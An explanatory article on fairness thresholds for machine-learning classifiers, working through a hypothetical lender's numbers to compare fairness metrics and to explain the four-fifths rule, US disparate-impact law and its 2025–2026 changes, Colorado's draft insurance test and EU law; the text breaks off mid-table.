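# Fairness thresholds for machine-learning models: the law, the choice of metric, and model selection under a constraint

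## What a fairness threshold on a model is

A fairness threshold is a number that a machine-learning model's results for different groups of people must meet. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests. Under this rule, a test is suspect if one group passes it at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Companies and public bodies now use statistical models to sort people in similar ways. In a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, the civil-rights lawyer Chiraag Bains lists job screening, home loans, rentals, benefits-fraud checks and bail among the models' uses.

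A fairness threshold is easy to state as a number, but the number has no meaning until someone decides which results to compare, for which people, and what happens when the model misses the threshold. The field's vocabulary makes these decisions harder. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) tried to catalogue the terminology in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and found it "wildly inconsistent".

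### From a score to a decision

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier predicts something unknown about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, from information on file, such as income and credit history. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases whose outcomes are known. The model usually gives each person a score, ideally the probability of the outcome given everything on file. The institution then picks a decision cutoff and approves everyone who scores above it.

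The right cutoff depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong refusal. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the standard result that if the two are equally bad, the rule with the fewest errors approves anyone whose chance of the good outcome exceeds one half. If a wrong approval is worse, the cutoff should be higher.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. Its model sorts applicants into four score bands.

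| Probability of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Expected profit per loan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | +0.7 | approve |
| 0.7 | 300 | 300 | +0.1 | approve |
| 0.5 | 200 | 300 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0.3 | 100 | 200 | −1.1 | refuse |
| All bands | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |

A loan to someone who repays with probability *p* earns, on average, *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2, or 3*p* − 2. This profit is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds, so the lender approves only the top two bands. It makes 700 loans in group A and 500 in group B. Of these 1,200 borrowers, 960 repay and 240 default, for a profit of 960 − 480 = 480.

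The score is calibrated, so 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in either group, and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. The groups differ only in how many people fall into each score band, and therefore in their base rates (the share of each group that would repay), which are 70% in A and 60% in B. Even so, 70% of A's applicants get a loan, compared with 50% of B's. People who argue over fairness thresholds disagree about whether that gap is a fault and, if so, whose fault it is.

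### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is one who defaults. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is one who would have defaulted. The example includes all four counts, but a real lender never sees the last two because it didn't make those loans.

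| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 570 | 390 |
| False positives | 130 | 110 |
| False negatives | 130 | 210 |
| True negatives | 170 | 290 |
| Selection rate: approvals as a share of all applicants | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| True-positive rate: approvals as a share of those who would repay | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| False-positive rate: approvals as a share of those who would default | 43.3% | 27.5% |
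| Precision: repayers as a share of those approved | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The true-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, since both have the true positives on top. They differ in the denominator: the first divides by everyone who would repay, the second by everyone who got a loan. (In group A the two happen to agree, because 700 people would repay and 700 people got loans.)

Different rates calculated from the same 2,000 decisions can support opposite conclusions about how the lender treats B. An applicant from B who would repay has a 65% chance of getting a loan, against 81% for a similar applicant from A, which looks like harsh treatment of B. But 22% of B's approved borrowers default, against 19% of A's, so a critic who looked only at precision might conclude that the lender had been lenient with B.

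Overall accuracy, the share of applicants whom the model sorts correctly, is 74% in A and 68% in B. Accuracy alone is a poor guide. In an example from *Classification*, a model that always predicts no fatal traffic accident is right about nearly every individual but worthless for assessing risk.

### Two numbers called "threshold"

In machine learning, "threshold" most often means the decision cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use it this way in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) when they discuss "race-specific thresholds" for detaining defendants before trial. In their example, white defendants are detained if they score above 4, and Black defendants only if they score above 6. Watkins, McKenna and Chen discuss a different number in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule, which appears as τ in the formula they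 criticise.

The lender approves or refuses each applicant by comparing that person's score with a decision cutoff, here a repayment probability of two-thirds. A fairness threshold applies to a comparison between groups and is used to judge the lender's decisions taken together. The comparison might be the impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the highest. For this lender the ratio is 50 / 70 = 0.714, which does not meet a fairness threshold of 0.80.

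The two numbers are linked, though, because moving the cutoff changes the impact ratio. If the lender approved only the top band, it would make 400 loans in A and 200 in B. The impact ratio would drop to 0.5, while the fairness threshold would still be 0.80.

### The six parts of a fairness requirement

For two auditors to check a fairness threshold in the same way, it must specify six things: the metric, the groups, the population measured, the form of comparison, the numerical limit, and the consequence of failing to meet it. If the requirement says only that "the impact ratio must be at least 0.80", two auditors could apply it to the same lender and disagree.

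The metric is the rate being compared. Employment cases usually use selection rates, while much of the research literature uses error rates such as the true-positive rate. The choice matters a great deal for the lender. B's selection rate is 0.714 times A's, its true-positive rate is 0.798 times A's, which narrowly misses a threshold of 0.80, and its precision is 0.96 times A's.

Watkins and colleagues point out that the formula common in computer science divides by the majority group's rate, whereas the 1978 guideline divides by the highest rate of any group. The two formulas give different results whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

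The choice of population to measure can by itself decide the result. Suppose the lender put a short questionnaire before its application form and used it to turn away everyone in the lowest band. No lending decision would change, but A would now have 900 applicants on record and B 800, so the selection rates would be 77.8% and 62.5%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.714 to 0.804. Courts face the same difficulty. Watkins and colleagues ask whether the hiring of women as firefighters in Brooklyn should be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. They note that some claimants have lost because they chose too broad a population. According to Bains, the comparison in employment cases must be with people who were qualified and available for the job.

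The comparison may be a ratio, a difference or a test of statistical significance. The lender's selection rates have a ratio of 0.714 and a difference of 20 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether approvals or refusals are counted, since the lender refuses members of B 1.67 times as often as members of A. When approval rates are high, the approval ratio can be close to 1 even though the refusal ratio is far from it. If a lender approved 99% of one group and 97% of another, the approval ratio would be 0.98, but the second group would be refused three times as often.

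The number is the part of a threshold that people quote, but it means little without knowing what happens when a model misses it. A miss may prompt a regulator to investigate, or it may shift the burden of proof in court, so that the institution must justify itself. A rule may require only that the institution publish the figure, or it may forbid use of the model altogether.

Mixing up these consequences is a common and serious error. Watkins and colleagues criticise a formula, adopted by popular software toolkits, under which a data set "has disparate impact" when the ratio is 0.8 or lower. They object that a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with few resources use the ratio to decide where to investigate. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and even a significant gap is only the first step in a case.

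### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The court's next step depends on the distinction in American discrimination law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm because of race, sex, disability or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, regardless of intent. If the lender demanded a higher score from members of B because they belonged to B, that would be disparate treatment. With one cutoff for everyone, the claim against the lender could only be disparate impact, and the dispute would mostly be about whether the harm was justified.

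The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for every job above its lowest tier. After decades of unequal schooling in the state, Black applicants met these requirements far less often, and the evidence showed no relation between the requirements and job performance. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

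The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) summarizes the three steps of a case under Title VII. The steps are easiest to follow with the lender's numbers, treating its loans as if they were jobs.

1. Disparity. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disproportionate harm. Here the practice is the cutoff at two-thirds, and the harm is a selection rate of 50% against 70%.
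2. Business necessity. The burden moves to the defendant, who must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The lender would answer that every loan below its cutoff loses money on average.
3. Less discriminatory alternative. The claimant can still win by showing that another available practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity, and that the defendant refuses to adopt it. Against the lender, this might be a model with better data that recognised more of the 210 people in B who would have repaid and were refused.

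A fairness threshold can be used at the first step to indicate that the disparity is large enough to matter, but it cannot settle the other two steps. A lender with a ratio of 0.714 may have a complete defence, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may still lose if the gap is statistically significant and a better model was available.

The reach of this test has changed quickly. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as they could. For employment, the law firm Ogletree stresses that the three steps are in the statute and that no agency can repeal them. But the executive branch now reads them narrowly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Under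 its reading, an employer needs only a rational business purpose at the second step, and a claimant must bring specific evidence of an equally effective alternative at the third. Before the opinion was issued, Bains argued that the administration's campaign rests on legal errors and that the doctrine remains the law. Law360 reported that by October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

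The change has gone further in credit. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in a rule of April 22, 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* page now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027.

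Mortgage lenders also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its rules on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts. Some states have taken the opposite approach. According to a summary on Mondaq, New Jersey's new rules keep all three steps for claims under the state's discrimination law. As of December 2026, an impact ratio of 0.714 has no consequence under Regulation B, but the same ratio from a hiring test could still support the first step of a Title VII case.

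## Find out whether the law sets a number

The lender's impact ratio of 0.714 matters legally in some places but not in others. Before it picks a fairness metric, the lender needs to know which laws cover its decisions and whether any of them sets a number. Only a few rules attach a consequence to a number. US enforcement agencies, for example, have treated hiring tests with impact ratios below four-fifths as suspect, and Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department limited how unevenly the company could deliver housing advertisements. Other rules require a calculation but set no minimum. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools, but no ratio is unlawful in itself. Most discrimination law states its standard only in words, and a court decides case by case whether a gap is large enough to need a justification.

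What a company needs depends on the kind of rule. If the law attaches a consequence to a specific number, a developer can write that number into the training code. If the law requires the company to calculate a figure, the company needs data on applicants' race or sex, which many companies do not hold. If the law states its standard in words, the company also needs a record of why it used the model and which alternatives it tried, because a good ratio does not settle whether it complied with the law.

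### The four-fifths rule

The 80% figure comes from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of 32 specialists to write guidelines on employment tests, and the state published them in October 1972. According to Dan Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, some of the panel wanted a statistical test, but the commission's field staff could not be expected to run one, so the panel settled for a ratio. It chose 80% as a compromise between members who favoured 70% and members who favoured 90%.

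Federal agencies were meanwhile issuing competing guidelines. In 1978 they agreed on a common text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026) lists the adopting agencies as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments, and the Civil Service Commission.

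Under section 4D, if a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the enforcement agencies will "generally" regard this as "evidence of adverse impact". If the rate is above four-fifths, they generally will not. The rule describes how agencies will behave and places no duty on courts. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies called the figure a rule of thumb that was "not intended as a legal definition".

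The same paragraph makes exceptions in both directions. A gap that passes the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. Suppose a hiring test passes 700 of 1,000 applicants from A and 630 of 1,000 from B. The impact ratio is 0.90, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the test treated both groups alike. An agency could pursue the employer if it also judged the gap of seven percentage points to matter in practice.

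A ratio below 0.80, however, may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. If A and B had ten applicants each, and seven from A and five from B passed, the ratio would be 0.714, the same as the lender's. One more pass in B would raise it to 0.857. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as seven to five about two times in three, so the result is hardly evidence of a real difference between the groups. The agencies can then look at results over a longer period, or at results from the same test used elsewhere. A ratio below 0.80 also may not count if an employer's special recruiting has drawn in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

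Under the Guidelines, an employer that fails the four-fifths test can either change its selection procedure or validate it, which means producing evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. Agencies therefore use the 0.80 figure to decide when to expect that evidence.

The Guidelines also allowed agencies to look at the hiring process as a whole and, in most cases, ignore unequal pass rates at a single stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to make this a defence. Connecticut had used a written examination as the first stage of promotion to supervisor. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. The Court held that this final result did not defeat the claim of the Black candidates whom the examination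 had screened out. For a company that uses a model to screen applications before interviews, the case is a reason to measure the model's own results as well as the final hires.

Watkins and colleagues say that courts prefer significance tests because of much the same concerns that led the agencies to write the exceptions. They add that regulators use the four-fifths rule only in employment. A bank that holds its credit model to 0.80 is applying a hiring guideline, and meeting it has never given lenders the limited reassurance it gave employers.

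### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado came closer than any other state to a binding numerical test for models. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models built on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly, and it left the details to the state's insurance regulator. In 2023 the regulator circulated a draft test for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The data in question included credit scores, shopping and social-media habits, home ownership, education and court records. An insurer that used them would have had to go through these steps every year:

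1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address, with a statistical method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. The categories were Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.
2. Test whether approval rates for each of the first three groups differ from the white rate. The insurer would fit a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. It could adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the p-value was 0.05 or more, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap, the test ended there.
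3. Measure the size of any significant gap. Below five percentage points, the test ended. At five points or more, the insurer had to go on.
4. Look for the variables responsible. The insurer would fit one regression with all its underwriting variables and a second with the same variables plus estimated race, then compare the weight on each outside variable in the two. If the weight differed, the variable and any model using it were "unfairly discriminatory".
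5. Take reasonable steps to remedy the problem, and test whether they worked.

A parallel test for premiums checked whether a group paid significantly more per $1,000 of cover and whether its rate was at least 5% above the average for all policies.

If a life insurer had the lender's approval rates and made no adjustments, its 20-point gap would take it straight to the fourth step. The four-fifths rule gives a matching result here, but the two tests often disagree because the insurance test uses the difference between approval rates and the four-fifths rule uses their ratio. The table assumes 1,000 applicants in each group, which makes every gap in it statistically significant.

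| Approval rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Difference | Colorado draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.71 | evidence of adverse impact | 20 points | test the variables |
| 95% and 88% | 0.93 | generally no evidence | 7 points | test the variables |
| 10% and 6% | 0.60 | evidence of adverse impact | 4 points | stop |

Colorado's form of comparison is the stricter of the two when nearly everyone is approved and the more lenient when few are. A company that copies one of these rules to set its fairness threshold should check whether its own approval rates are high or low.

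Insurers and actuaries objected to the draft. One possible reason is that the second step did not allow adjustments for medical history or prescriptions, although the draft listed both among "traditional underwriting factors". Life insurers price the risk of death, and rates of serious illness differ between groups, so an insurer that turned people down only because of diagnosed illness could show a gap of more than five points even if its outside data contributed nothing. Someone defending the draft could answer that the early steps only determined which insurers had to look further, and that the fourth step did include health factors.

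The fourth step has a more serious fault because the draft set no tolerance. Any change in a variable's weight after race was added to the regression counted against that variable. If a credit score loses much of its weight, it was probably standing in for race, but adding a factor to a regression on real data nearly always shifts the other weights slightly. In logistic regression, they can shift even when the new factor is unrelated to the rest. Read literally, the draft would have ruled out almost every outside variable used by an insurer that crossed the five-point line.

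The state never adopted the test, so the five-point trigger has never had legal force. Insurers still had to describe their testing in annual reports, and they asked the regulator what to write. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived that item only for the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The regulator reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's summary, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026), the waiver now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the state adopts testing rules. The rest of the regulation on insurers' use of models still applies.

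### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

While Colorado's number remained in draft, the federal government began to withdraw its own. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, instructs agencies on what to enforce and which regulations to reconsider. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so employers' and lenders' statutory duties did not change, but the chance of a federal investigation fell at once. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Labor Department sent the White House a final rule to cut back the department's anti-discrimination regulations for people in government programmes. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

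In credit, the government changed the regulation itself. Under the old Regulation B, a neutral lending policy with uneven effects could be challenged unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by less uneven means. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule of April 22, 2026, in force since July 21, removed that test. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that a lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. The hypothetical lender can therefore keep its cutoff at two-thirds without defending the 20-point gap under Regulation B, but it cannot add a postcode variable to exclude members of group B.

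Two lawsuits now challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs, including BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test models for discrimination, filed the first in Washington on May 27. In their complaint, they argue that the Bureau contradicted fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers brought the second in the federal court for Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) announced on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

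The outcome is hard to predict. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in Washington to appeal and the question to reach the Supreme Court, where the plaintiffs may struggle because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. But since 2024 federal courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so the Bureau's reading does not decide the question. In the meantime, the Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith from liability for doing so, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

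In employment, the agencies are abandoning the Guidelines one by one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over the Civil Service Commission's role in federal hiring, went first with an interim rule that took effect on July 31. In a statement on the rule, OPM (2026) relied on the Justice Department's June 9 opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The rule removes references to the Guidelines from the federal hiring regulations, which never applied to private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection methods that are job-related and based on a sound analysis of the work.

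The EEOC's withdrawal would matter more to private employers, and the agency has split it into two actions. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that one would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, without public comment. The agency projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other, a proposal that does require public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360 reported that the EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule appears to remain in the EEOC's Guidelines. Even after a final rule, other agencies could keep applying their own copies of the Guidelines.

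Employers would also lose two protections under the rescission. Since 1978, the agencies have generally not pursued employers with a ratio above 0.80, and employers below it have had an officially approved way to validate their tests. The National Law Review calls the second protection a safe harbour and expects that courts may keep using the Guidelines' validation principles because they rest on decades of research and precedent. It advises employers to keep their records.

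The EEOC also plans to stop collecting the annual reports in which employers with 100 or more staff list their workforce by job category, race and sex. It argues that the reports had "limited practical utility" for enforcement. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to notice a disparity.

### What still applies in the United States

Title VII still contains the three-step test that Congress added in 1991, and workers can sue under it without the government's support. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that class actions often depend on showing a statistically significant disparity, and that a claimant will generally bring the claim against the employer that used a hiring tool, whoever built it. A vendor's assurance that its product "passes four-fifths" therefore gives an employer little protection.

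The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act covers disparate impact, but warned that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the statistical gap. The housing department has proposed deleting its own regulations, which it can do, but it cannot overrule that decision. If the hypothetical lender's loans are mortgages, a claimant could still use the 0.714 ratio to begin a case. If they are car loans, the claimant would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the credit statute.

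States are filling some of the gap in enforcement. Fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on September 17 affirming that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment, among other fields, and that they would keep enforcing them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

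New Jersey has gone furthest. On December 15, 2025, its civil-rights division adopted a full set of disparate-impact rules covering jobs, housing and home loans, and state officials have said that the provisions on automated tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block the rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. The association says that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas under Title VII the claimant must identify one.

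That is an opponent's reading, and no judge had ruled on it when Romero wrote. If the reading is right, no impact ratio below 1 would protect a New Jersey lender from a claim, and the search for alternatives would matter far more than the ratio.

California and Illinois have extended their employment law to automated tools, but neither state sets a number for how large a discriminatory effect must be to break the law. Under California's regulations, in force since October 2025, a court can weigh whether an employer tested its system for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one.

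New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, told insurers in a July 2024 circular letter to calculate whether their outside data and models have a disproportionate adverse effect on protected groups. If they do, the insurer should identify a legitimate reason and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. The letter lists measures an insurer might use, including the adverse impact ratio and differences in average outcomes, but sets no limit for any of them. The insurer has to choose its own metric and threshold and be ready to defend both to an examiner.

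Colorado has also scaled back its broader regulation of AI. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in lending, hiring and other important decisions, but it set no numerical limit on disparities. The legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. The insurance law of 2021 is separate, and its duties remain.

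### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring and the screening of job applicants as high-risk uses. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a numerical limit. A developer that looked for bias and dealt with it appropriately could therefore comply with the article even if its system still produced unequal selection rates.

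These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

More detail may come from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Such standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Following the draft now gives a company a head start, but it doesn't yet provide that legal protection.

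Europe's older discrimination law already applies, whether or not a model made the decision. Its counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Claimants can show the disadvantage with statistics or in other ways. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none.

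The European Court of Justice declined to name a figure in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). The case concerned a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men met the condition and 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89 and a gap of 8.5 points. That ratio would generally satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the gap exceeds Colorado's five-point trigger. The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women qualified, and thought that, on their face, these figures did not show this. It added that a smaller gap could also count if it persisted over a long period, and sent the case back. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the gap had lasted long enough to need a justification, and that the government had supplied one.

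## Choose the fairness metric

Most legal rules that contain a number compare selection rates, but a threshold of 0.80 could apply to any of the common metrics. The table shows how the hypothetical lender's model performs on each.

| Metric | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Meets 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 70.0% | 50.0% | 0.714 | no |
| Equal opportunity | True-positive rate | 81.4% | 65.0% | 0.798 | no, narrowly |
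| Equalized odds | True-positive rate; false-positive rate | 81.4%; 43.3% | 65.0%; 27.5% | 0.798; 0.635 | no |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 81.4% | 78.0% | 0.958 | yes |
| Calibration | Repayment rate at each score | 90, 70, 50, 30% | 90, 70, 50, 30% | 1.00 in each band | yes |

Each metric reflects a different view of what a lender owes its applicants and has its own data requirements and weaknesses. In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, and *S* is the model's score. Pr(*D* = 1 | A) is the probability of approval for a member of group A.

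### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

Pr(*D* = 1 | A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | B)

Demographic parity reflects the moral view that both groups should have the same chance of getting a loan. Some defenders think the groups do not really differ in what matters for the decision. Others accept that they differ but attribute the difference to past injustice, which they think the lender should not pass on. An auditor can calculate the metric on the day the lender decides, because it requires only the decisions and each person's group.

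The main objection to demographic parity is that it doesn't take into account whether anyone repays. To equalize its selection rates by lending more, the lender would have to make 200 extra loans in B to people with an even chance of default. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the example of a model that predicts physical strength, which would be nearly useless if it had to pass men and women at the same rate. They also prove that if the true rates of two groups differ, the best model that satisfies demographic parity has an average accuracy across the groups of 100% minus half the difference. For the lender, whose groups repay at 70% and 60%, that maximum is 95%.

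A legal rule on selection rates starts from demographic parity, even if it tolerates a gap. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) write the four-fifths rule for two groups as the requirement that δ times each group's selection rate must not exceed the other's. Setting δ = 1 requires exact demographic parity, and δ = 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule. In both cases, only a large enough gap between the rates needs an explanation.

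Starting with selection rates suits an enforcement agency because an investigator can count applicants and hires, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The performance records of those hired may also be unreliable, since the supervisors who wrote them could share the bias under investigation. Performance becomes relevant at the second step of an American disparate-impact case, where the employer can defend the gap as a business necessity. A company that copies the 0.80 test into its training code without that second step has adopted a stricter rule than the law's.

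### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, B)

Equal opportunity rests on the claim that creditworthy people (*Y* = 1) deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires that people who would default (*Y* = 0) have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A perfectly accurate model would satisfy both metrics even if the groups repaid at different rates, which is their main advantage over demographic parity.

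To calculate either metric, the lender needs to know who would have repaid, including among the applicants it refused, whose outcomes it never sees. Both metrics also depend on accurate outcome labels, the records that mark each past case as repaid or defaulted.

Equalized odds has another problem in lending. The lender approves would-be defaulters more often in A than in B, which violates the metric. But a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off, as Yeom and Tschantz note, citing Liu and colleagues, so the lower approval rate may have spared some people in B that harm. Equal opportunity avoids this problem by ignoring defaulters. That is convenient for a lender, but it would be a serious omission in a model that decides who goes to jail.

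### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity requires approval to carry the same information in each group:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, B)

Under predictive parity, if 81.4% of approved borrowers in group A repay, about the same share should repay in group B. Otherwise the lender seems to be holding one group to a lower standard. A lender can measure predictive parity more easily than the error rates because doing so requires outcomes only for approved borrowers. According to *FairBED* (2026), the metric is gaining priority in healthcare, where a doctor needs to know how far to trust a positive result.

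Its main weakness is that it puts almost no limit on how few people in a group the lender approves. Yeom and Tschantz prove this in general, and the lender's table gives a simple example. If the lender approved only seven people in B, four from the top band and three from the second, their expected repayment rate would be 81.4%, exactly the same as A's, but B's selection rate would be 0.7%.

Calibration applies the same idea to the score before the lender turns it into a decision. For every score *s*:

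Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, B)

A stricter version, which the lender's model meets, also requires this shared rate to equal the score. Without calibration, the same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) examined scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who interpreted the same score the same way for both groups would have overestimated the women's risk of reoffending.

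Some philosophers think calibration is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes this view to Hedden, who argues that using a score that carries different evidential weight in two groups means treating people differently because of their group. Hu replies that an imperfect model cannot be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to. The lender's scores might be calibrated for A and B but not for the young and the old.

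A calibrated score can also discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the problem to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose A and B lived in separate districts and the lender scored people by district alone. Everyone in A would score 0.7 and everyone in B 0.6, and both scores would be right on average. The lender would approve all of A and none of B with its cutoff at two-thirds, rejecting even the 200 people in B who have a 90% chance of repaying. Calibration is therefore a reasonable minimum for a score, but it gives little protection against discrimination unless the lender also uses the information that separates good risks from bad ones within each group.

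### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed another metric for European law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Because European courts judge each case in context, they argued, software cannot decide one, but it can give judges a consistent figure to start from. The proposed figure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect:

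disparity = (B's share of refusals) − (B's share of approvals)

Across all the lender's applicants, B accounts for 62.5% of refusals and 41.7% of approvals, a disparity of 20.8 percentage points. Suppose a court accepts steady employment as a legitimate factor, and the applicants divide as follows.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's share of refusals | B's share of approvals | Disparity |
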